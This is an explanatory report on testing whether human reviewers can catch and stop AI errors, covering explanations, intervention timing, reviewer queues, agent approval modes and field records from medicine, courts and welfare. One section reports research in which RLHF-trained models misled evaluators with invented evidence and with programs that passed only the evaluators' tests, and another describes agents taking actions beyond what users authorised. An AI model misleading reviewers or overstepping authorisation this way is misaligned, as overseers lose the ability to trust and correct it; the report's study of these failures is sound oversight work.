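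Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found some support for this view in their last experiment. They suspected that people who saw the formula had too much to take in and overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. When they added a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of features, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistake about as well as people who didn't see it. The law students who checked default judgments may have benefited similarly, since their assistant quoted the passages it relied on. By contrast, a member of the public cannot quickly check whether a mole's border is suspiciously irregular.

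However, a quick check covers only the facts cited in the explanation. The payslip on page 4 may be genuine while a second loan, missing from the explanation, makes the repayments unaffordable. An evaluator testing this kind of explanation should therefore include some wrong outputs in which every quoted fact is accurate.

### Seeing the advice first

Showing the AI's answer first may also affect understanding, because reviewers may then look only for reasons to agree with it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to judge each photograph before seeing the AI's advice or to see the advice straight away. The second group then reconsidered with the advice hidden, so everyone made two decisions.

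The researchers called participants "deferential" if they were never right on a photograph that the AI got wrong. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential members of the public by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among doctors who received written explanations, the increase was 19 points, which is only roughly four people, because the 153 doctors were split into eight groups of about 19. Seeing the advice first had no detectable effect on final accuracy for either doctors or the public.

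The measure also exaggerates deference. A doctor who ignores the AI and is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of getting two photographs wrong (0.885²), and would count as deferential if the AI was wrong about the same two. This affects both orders equally, so it doesn't bias the comparison, but the share of doctors counted as deferential doesn't show how many followed the AI. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's university department, says more confidently that doctors who saw the advice first became "noticeably more likely to defer to it".

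Other evidence is mixed on whether reviewers do better when they judge a case before seeing the model's output. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they saw the model. Those who later saw its formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the earlier experiments, though other parts of the procedure had also changed. Schlicker and colleagues found no evidence that judging first helped in their heart-sound study. An organisation can test which order suits its own reviewers by randomising the order and comparing how many wrong outputs they accept under each.

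### Output that reviewers cannot judge unaided

All of these tests assume that somebody knows the right answer. As models take on harder tasks, reviewers increasingly approve work they could not have produced and cannot fully check, such as a long program or a summary of a book they haven't read. They may judge an output by how convincing it looks, and training a model on their approval may teach it to produce convincing outputs.

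Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small, now long outdated models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, usually with a program that imitates their ratings. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The other wrote short programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to test. Evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

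| Task and source of the training signal | Catch rate before and after | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 59.0% → 34.9% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general ratings of chatbots | 53.3% → 29.8% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70.4% → 52.1% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, although correct outputs were hardly more common. In the first row, their judgments after the training were worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier.

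The trained models' arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing invented evidence, or real quotations chosen to support the wrong answer. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the version from before training passed 58.3% but usually failed the evaluators' first test. Wen and colleagues had rewarded programs during training for passing the two simplest tests in the set, because evaluators also relied on a few simple tests.

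Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the program rating the answers was never given the stories, so it could reward an answer for being persuasive but not for being correct. In about 86–88% of cases, the model was given too little of the story to work out the answer. When they repeated the training from the table's second row with a newer model and the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the harmful pattern disappeared.

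According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regarded the limited information as part of a realistic design, but their paper does not mention it. The re-examination covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing. It did not fall as the ratings rose, however, so the original result may have depended partly on the older model. They accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say that this has happened in products trained on their users' feedback.

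The dispute is about how the models came to write misleading answers. It does not affect the finding that experienced readers and programmers, working under a time limit, missed more errors when the wrong answers were better presented. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which is consistent with both explanations.

For work of this kind, the reference standard has to come from experts with no time limit or from a full set of tests. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training although the model had barely improved, so an organisation that tracked only approvals would have wrongly recorded a large improvement.

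## Checking whether reviewers can intervene in time

A reviewer can know that an output is wrong and still be too late to stop it. Intervention prevents harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to irreversible harm

Both sides of the comparison are measured from the moment the system makes the mistake. Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's payments to suppliers, and the bank sends each payment ten minutes after the agent enters it. The agent enters €48,000 instead of €4,800. The table gives invented times for the reviewer's response.

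| Part | Ends when | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The reviewer sees that the amount looks wrong | 3 min |
| Decide | The reviewer has checked the invoice and wants to cancel | 2 min |
| Act | The reviewer has found the payment and sent the command | 1 min |
| Take effect | The bank has removed the payment | 30 s |

The total is six and a half minutes, which leaves three and a half minutes to spare. If the reviewer had been away from her desk for five minutes, the money would have gone out. A faster cancel button would save a few seconds, but an alert for unusually large amounts could save most of the first three minutes.

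Some harm builds up over time and has no single deadline for stopping it. If an agent sends a wrong letter to 20 customers a minute, the evaluator should report how many letters went out before the stop took effect. Other harm is immediate, as when an agent emails a confidential file to a customer. This leaves no time to intervene, so a person has to approve the action beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "notification rather than control" for cases where an agent asks for approval only after an irreversible action.

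### Running a drill

An evaluator can measure these times by planting an error and timing the response. The drill should run on a copy of the system, so that no real payment goes out. It should involve the people who would normally be on duty, and they shouldn't know when it will happen. Software can record when the agent made the mistake, when the reviewer opened the case and when the command took effect, but not when the reviewer noticed something. The evaluator can ask reviewers to press a "something looks wrong" button, or treat noticing and deciding as one interval. Some drills should take place at night or simulate the first person on call not answering.

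The average response time can hide failures. Suppose the evaluator seeds 20 wrong payments, and reviewers notice 15 but cancel only 12 before the bank sends them. The catch rate is 75%, and the median response time might be six minutes, well within the limit. But the reviewers prevented only 60% of the wrong payments, and this is the figure to report.

A stop function, even one required by law, doesn't guarantee that a system will be in a safe state after it stops. Some drills should therefore issue a stop command in the middle of a task and then check the system's state. Take an agent that moves 500 customers to a new billing system by copying each record and then deleting the old one. If someone stops it after 212 customers, the new system should hold 212 records and the old one 288. A stop between the copy and the deletion could leave customer 213 in both systems, and that customer would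 receive two bills. The evaluator should also check whether queued commands still run, whether any other agents the first one started have stopped, and whether restarting the task repeats work.

Undoing the damage is often harder than stopping the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents act very fast or take irreversible actions. In the 95 failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or tool flagged a problem in 31%, but no response removed the faulty state. In their analysis, restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model made these judgements from records of the runs, so they show what to test for, not how often rollback fails in practice. Wang and colleagues also note that with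 current rollback tools, a restored agent can repeat completed actions, including payments.

### Having enough reviewers

Reviewers can't intervene in time if cases wait too long for attention. If an organisation receives 100 approval requests an hour and each takes four minutes to review properly, it needs 400 minutes of review an hour, or 6.7 reviewers. To keep up, three reviewers could spend only 108 seconds on each case. These figures assume that reviewers work all 60 minutes of every hour. If they review for 50, the organisation needs eight people, and three would have 90 seconds per case.

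If the three reviewers insist on taking four minutes per case, they finish 45 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 55 an hour. After eight hours, 440 cases are waiting, nearly ten hours of work for the team. A drill with an empty queue would not reveal this problem.

A team large enough for the average workload may still be too small, because requests don't arrive evenly. The table uses Erlang C, a standard formula from queueing theory, to estimate how long a request waits before anyone looks at it. It assumes that 100 requests an hour arrive at random, that review times vary around an average of four minutes, and that reviewers take no breaks.

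| Reviewers | Share of their time spent reviewing | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 10 min |
| 8 | 83% | 1 min 36 s |
| 9 | 74% | 32 s |

Seven reviewers can barely keep up with the work, but the average wait alone would use up all ten minutes in the payment example. An eighth reviewer would cut the average wait by more than eight minutes.

Peak hours make waits longer. Suppose 160 requests an hour arrive between 9:00 and 11:00, and 80 an hour for the other six hours of the day. The daily average is still 100. Seven reviewers can finish 105 an hour, so by 11:00 about 110 cases are waiting and a new request waits about an hour. The team then reduces the backlog by only 25 cases an hour and doesn't clear it until almost 15:30. The evaluator should therefore measure waits by time of day and check whether the queue puts cases with the least time left first.

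The system also needs a rule for requests that nobody reviews in time. If they expire, the work is delayed but the organisation keeps control of it. If they go ahead automatically, some outputs will take effect without review when there are too few reviewers.

### Whether an objection counts

A reviewer may respond quickly and still have no real power to change the result. To test this, the evaluator can follow a sample of rejected outputs for a month to see whether the rejections stand. If managers reversed 30 of 40 rejections, most of them had no lasting effect. The managers may have been right, so independent experts should judge the reversed cases.

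The evaluator should also find out how much more work it takes to reject a case than to accept it. If accepting takes 20 seconds and rejecting takes three minutes because of a form, a reviewer with a target for finished cases has a reason to accept doubtful ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval.

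The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies rules to immigration records and recommends actions for staff to consider. The Home Office's *IPIC Reporting and Offender Management (ROM) User Guide* (2023) shows that staff can accept a recommendation, reject it or place it on hold. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests. According to its *Automating the hostile environment*, rejecting a recommendation takes more effort because officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. It also reports that officials can change a rejection for longer than an acceptance, so an official who wrongly accepts a recommendation has less time to correct the mistake than one who wrongly rejects it.

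In the *Decision notice* (2024) from the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office disputes that IPIC makes decisions and says the tool only helps staff choose which case to work on next. The Home Office says that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. Accepting a recommendation does not itself trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in another system, which gives them another chance to stop a mistake. However, having no target for acceptances doesn't rule out the pressure to finish cases that worries Privacy International.

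Requiring officials to give reasons for rejecting a recommendation is useful because an organisation can learn from them. But without reasons for acceptances, an auditor can't tell careful agreement from a quick click. This difference in the rules doesn't prove that officials approve too much. Privacy International, which complained to the regulator about the tool in August 2025, published a statement from representatives of affected people that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. An organisation could test the effect of the difference by asking a random half of its reviewers to give a short reason for every decision, then comparing how many seeded errors each half rejects.

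### What drivers need to take back control

Researchers have studied sudden intervention most closely in automated cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reviewed earlier experiments, most of which tested urgent situations, and found that drivers took an average of about three seconds to respond to a takeover request. They then tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency. The median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds, so a warning designed for the median driver would come too late for many. At 110 km/h, a car travels nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds.

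Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, after a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when holding a device. Because experience helps, a reviewer will probably respond faster in a second drill than in a real emergency that comes without practice.

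A reviewer who takes control quickly may still use it badly. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. With the shorter warning, drivers acted sooner but generally responded worse. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An evaluator should therefore record what happens after the intervention as well as when it begins.

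These times are for a familiar task on a visible road, and most come from simulators. Someone who takes over from an AI agent may first have to read a long record of what it did, so an estimate in seconds would be optimistic.

### How often people interrupt AI agents

Many developers limit what an agent can do without a person. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use, using a July–October 2025 survey of people who build agents. Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% ran at most ten before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. In separate interviews about 20 systems, 16 teams said they used workflows with largely fixed steps. One team let its agent write reports about faults but not change the live system.

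Most of these systems also leave time for review. Of the 53 respondents who reported how long users would wait for an answer, 66% said minutes or longer. The survey is a weak guide to agents in general because Pan and colleagues recruited mainly through their own networks and events. They also warn against treating the figures as fixed estimates. The number of steps is a poor measure of risk, because ten steps that only read files may do less harm than one that sends money.

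As programmers gain experience, they give their agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that the rise in automatic approval described earlier happened gradually over about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

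Anthropic sees the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who stop after ten. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt in each turn. Interruptions also can't be counted as caught errors, because people interrupt for different reasons. An AI model classified the interruptions, and in 32% of them people stepped in to correct the agent or supply missing technical information. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% people already had enough help to continue alone.

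The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away for a minute can miss a whole turn. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September 2025 and early January 2026. If a user returns after 45 minutes, an early mistake may have affected all the work that followed.

In a separate analysis of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions, although some may have been simulations. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where reviewing every step is least practical.

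### Approving steps, plans or exceptions

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the current design of agents prevents the oversight it relies on. A user has to do her own job while supervising an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. Repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, and she may lose skills she no longer practises, as Bainbridge warned. If developers then train the agent on her approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than right.

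They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a longer task is under way. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but note that a tired person still has to read them. They also doubt that training models better will make oversight unnecessary, partly because people often prefer agreeable and confident answers even when these make them less sceptical.

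The argument about overload is stronger than the one about lost skill. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands supports the overload argument, since testers caught fewer of the commands late in long sessions. The evidence for lost skill comes partly from people's own accounts and from other uses of AI, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Experienced users also interrupt their agents more often, which suggests that some of them still watch what the agents do.

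Mitchell and colleagues propose reserving people's attention for decisions that need it. Developers could set limits within which the agent may act freely, require explicit approval for consequential actions, and group related changes for review. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, two of them irreversible. Approving every action at 15 seconds each takes 50 minutes. Reviewing the plan for five minutes and each irreversible action for four takes 13 minutes, and gives the reviewer much longer to think about the decisions that matter most.

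Approving a plan fits how people already work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most decisions about what to do, while the agent makes most decisions about how to do it. Users also reject plans far more often than individual requests. But the agent may not follow the approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. An evaluator can have an agent depart from an approved plan, for example by deleting files it was supposed to archive, and time how long the user takes to notice.

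Under supervision by exception, software allows routine actions and a person handles only the ones it flags. Claude Code's automatic mode works roughly this way. When its filter blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

There is some evidence that automatic mode prevents harm. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

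A person can't correct a mistake that the software fails to flag. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Anthropic's filter missed 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code does not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

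An evaluation of supervision by exception has to include actions that the filter allowed and drills in which the filter hands control back to the user. The user may not have looked at the task for an hour by then, so the drills should measure how long she takes to work out what the agent has done and whether her next instruction is right.

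## What records of deployed systems show in medicine, courts and public services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the cases and participants knew they were being studied. Records of working systems come from people doing their ordinary jobs, with real backlogs and consequences. But these records leave out much that an experimenter would have measured, usually including whether the reviewer was right.

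### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software can check it against the patient's record and warn of problems such as a possible interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Many of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor is in the same position as someone reviewing a model's advice.

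Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which override rates for these alerts ranged from 49% to 96% between health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission. When the centre reviewed its alerts, it judged 92% of them clinically insignificant.

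By that judgement, about four of the 48 alerts mattered. A doctor who recognised those four and dismissed the rest would have an override rate of 92%, but so would a doctor who dismissed 44 alerts without reading them and missed nearly all of the important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians overlook the true ones.

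Some alerts appear only because of a fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one that was meant to remind hospital staff to check a new patient's home medication. It also appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record, and the clinician's only sensible response was to override it.

Doctors may also override an alert while accepting its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital in 2020. Doctors overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. The most common reason they gave was "will monitor as recommended" (33%), and another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If those doctors did what they said, they rejected the advice outright in only about 37% of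 all alerts. But the reasons record only intentions, and a hurried doctor may pick whichever one closes the window fastest. Confirming that the promised monitoring took place would require checking the patients' later records.

Doctors seem to accept alerts more often when the alerts are more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) for patients whose genes slow their breakdown of these drugs. Doctors overrode 882 of them (37%), and the published counts show when.

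| Patient | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Had an NSAID before | 1,412 | 845 (60%) |
| No earlier NSAID | 949 | 37 (4%) |
| Breaks the drug down somewhat slowly | 2,019 | 778 (39%) |
| Breaks the drug down very slowly | 342 | 104 (30%) |

Almost all the overrides were for patients who had already taken such a drug. Their doctors may have known that they tolerated it, which is good evidence that the alert software lacked, or may simply have renewed an old prescription. The lower override rate for patients at greater genetic risk suggests that doctors paid some attention to the content of the warning. Family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52% of their alerts and emergency doctors only 4%. Emergency doctors probably renew fewer prescriptions, so the difference doesn't show that they were more careful.

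These counts don't show how many overrides were appropriate. To find out, a hospital would have to assess a sample of alerts, including some that the prescriber followed, because following a false alert can deprive a patient of a useful drug.

### An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has extended alerts to the whole consultation. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. While the clinician fills in the patient's record, AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks each part of it but leaves every decision to the clinician. The tool shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

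Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. Within each clinic, Penda had in effect assigned clinicians at random to work with or without the tool; 57 had it and 49 did not. For the second group, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without displaying them. This showed the researchers how many problems would have remained if nobody had seen a warning, a baseline that alert logs normally lack.

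Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. At the start this was 35–40% among clinicians both with and without the tool, so displaying the warnings had hardly changed what clinicians did. Penda then made the tool faster, arranged for respected clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their own rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

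When a visit was left in red, the clinician may have missed the warning, seen it without reading it, or read it and disagreed. To find out whether the warnings deserved attention, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error, by the colour of the tool's last check, and includes visits in which the colours were hidden.

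| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For treatment, red was a useful warning, although the physicians found no error in about a third of the visits that ended in red. A clinic that pushed its left-in-red rate to zero would therefore make clinicians follow some bad advice. Green was little reassurance, since a third of the green visits contained a treatment error that the tool had not flagged. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether a visit contained an error.

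Once Penda had begun its coaching, clinicians with the tool still made 12.7% fewer treatment errors than those without it (95% interval 6.8% to 18.3%) and 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (6.9% to 24.2%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. In the first month, when clinicians had the same model but left most of its warnings unresolved, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

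The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. The physicians judged written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the errors counted against the other group may have been steps its clinicians took but didn't record. The physicians also found fewer inappropriate medications in the tool group, which better notes alone would not easily explain. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error had a kappa of only 0.22. The median consultation took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Among the patients Penda reached by telephone eight days later, 3.8% of those in the tool group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

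Two deaths during the study show how hard it is to interpret a log of unheeded warnings. One patient was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the red warnings. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had the tool. The software produced several red warnings for the infant, but early in the study it didn't reliably display warnings or record whether anyone had acknowledged them. A simple count would show that the infant's clinician ignored the AI, but the clinician may never have seen a warning.

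### Prescription renewals in Utah

Most organisations that review an AI system's output hope to review less of it eventually. Utah is publicly testing such a reduction with the company Doctronic, whose AI system asks patients about their health and decides whether to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase. In later phases, physicians check decisions after they have taken effect.

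The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures:

| AI system's decision | Share of requests | Reviewing physician agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription | 72% | 91% |
| Pass the case to a physician | 28% | 69% |

Overall, the physicians agreed with the system in about 85% of cases. For 9% of the renewals it recommended, they wanted more information first, such as laboratory results. When they disagreed with the system's decision to pass on a case, they considered the decision too cautious.

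Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports a higher figure of 97%, the share of all recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians considered appropriate. This is another case of "discrepant resolution". The second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first did not approve, so the second review could only raise the figure. If a renewal counted as appropriate only when both physicians approved it, the figure could not be higher than 91%.

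The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from the information the AI system had gathered. They could therefore notice a worrying answer more easily than a question the system had failed to ask. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) raised a related concern in April, when it called for the pilot's suspension. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment because the patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That answers the objection for now, but it does not establish whether the review is good enough to justify the later phases.

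The state has other evidence. No one had reported a serious safety incident to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy when it posted its update, and Doctronic rated the disagreements in its analysis as posing at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, officials said that reviewers agreed with the AI system as often as with one another. This is the right comparison, but it is weaker evidence if all the reviewers depend on the same information gathered by the AI. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could check for this problem.

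Reports also differ on how much evidence is needed to end the first phase. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, describes a threshold of 250 patients, whereas Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 patients would provide little more than one case per drug. Even if none of the 250 renewals contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that Doctronic told regulators its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

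Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of its referrals too cautious. That may well help patients, but unless the system also gets better at recognising unsuitable requests, it will approve more renewals that it should have passed to a physician. The 91% describes the system before any such change, so physicians would have to review new cases before the company relied on it. Utah seems to have learned some lessons from the first pilot. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, a second company's renewal pilot will start with lower-risk drugs and include third-party evaluation.

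### Judges who depart from risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score that predicts the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. It is easy to count how often judges depart from the score's recommendation. The Dane County judge did so in about a quarter of the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation. It is much harder to tell whether these departures improve decisions, because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

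Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed new statistical methods to address this problem. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, describes their data, which cover one American city from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges there saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. When they overrode the recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Most of them did no better than if they had chosen the cases to override at random.

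The other 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. An average over the whole court would have hidden this, and a ban on overrides would have prevented their improvements. Before a court gives such judges more freedom than their colleagues, it should check that they still do better on new cases, because the top performers in any group are partly lucky.

Judges may depart from a risk score because they have aims it does not measure. A judge may release a father so that he keeps his job, or detain a man who has threatened a particular witness. Such decisions are not mistakes merely because they fail to reduce missed court dates. TechYes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024), a reposted news report, offers some evidence that judges think this way. It quotes the researcher Esthappan, who found that many judges used their own moral views of particular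 charges to decide when a score was legitimate. Some thought the scores gave too little weight to certain gun charges, for example.

This objection could explain the result that looks worst for the judges. If they override the score for reasons unrelated to the predicted risk, their overrides will look random to an evaluator who measures only that risk. But the objection is only a partial defence, because a judge who detains someone as dangerous is making a prediction, and it is fair to test it. Courts could separate the two kinds of override by asking judges to record whether they think the score is wrong about the risk or are deciding on other grounds. An evaluator could then compare the first kind with the outcomes, and a higher court or the legislature could decide whether the grounds for the second were acceptable.

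Reviewers can also follow a score for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. The economist Albright compared bail decisions in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with others in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, a high rate of agreement may partly measure how much protection the recommendation gives the judge. The comparison does not show whether the additional lenient decisions were good ones.

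*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) reports a more favourable result for parole officers, who supervise people after their release from prison. The officers could depart from the level of supervision that a risk score recommended, and when they chose closer supervision, less reoffending followed. Closer supervision may itself prevent crime, so choosing people for it at random might have had a similar effect. The result therefore doesn't show that the officers recognised dangerous people whom the score had missed. To credit the officers' judgement, an evaluator would need to know whether the people they chose benefited more than others with the same score would have.

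### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Some of the best field evidence for human review comes from a software fault at an American child welfare hotline. Call workers there decided whether the agency should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect, using a tool that estimated the family's risk from administrative records. For a time, the tool sometimes displayed a wrong score because the software miscalculated some of the inputs, including the family's previous contact with child welfare.

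De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, comparing the score workers saw with the one they should have seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

A worker who ignored the tool completely would produce the same pattern, because decisions based on the facts of a case agree more often with scores that reflect those facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked whether workers' decisions changed when the agency introduced the tool. The decisions did change, so the workers were using the scores, but they followed the wrong ones less often.

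*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to the workers' access to the correct information in the agency's data systems. Suppose the faulty software overlooks three earlier reports about a family and displays a low score. A worker who opens the family's record will see the three reports and have a reason to distrust the score, even without understanding how the model works.

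In one respect, this evidence is stronger than a result from a seeded-error test, because the errors were real, the workers had no reason to expect a test, and each decision affected a family. But workers were only "less likely to follow" the wrong scores, so they may still have followed many of them. The corrected score shows that the tool had made a mistake, but it is only a better calculation of risk and does not establish whether a particular child needed an investigation. This fault also contradicted records that workers could read, a clue they would not have had if the model had learned a misleading pattern from accurate records.

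### An experiment with discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is one of those less visible errors, and the best evidence on whether reviewers correct it comes from an experiment rather than from field records. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated.

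Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system giving it was biased, so the participants' review did not filter out the discrimination. The 55% doesn't show how far the advice influenced anyone, since people would have agreed with some of it anyway. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

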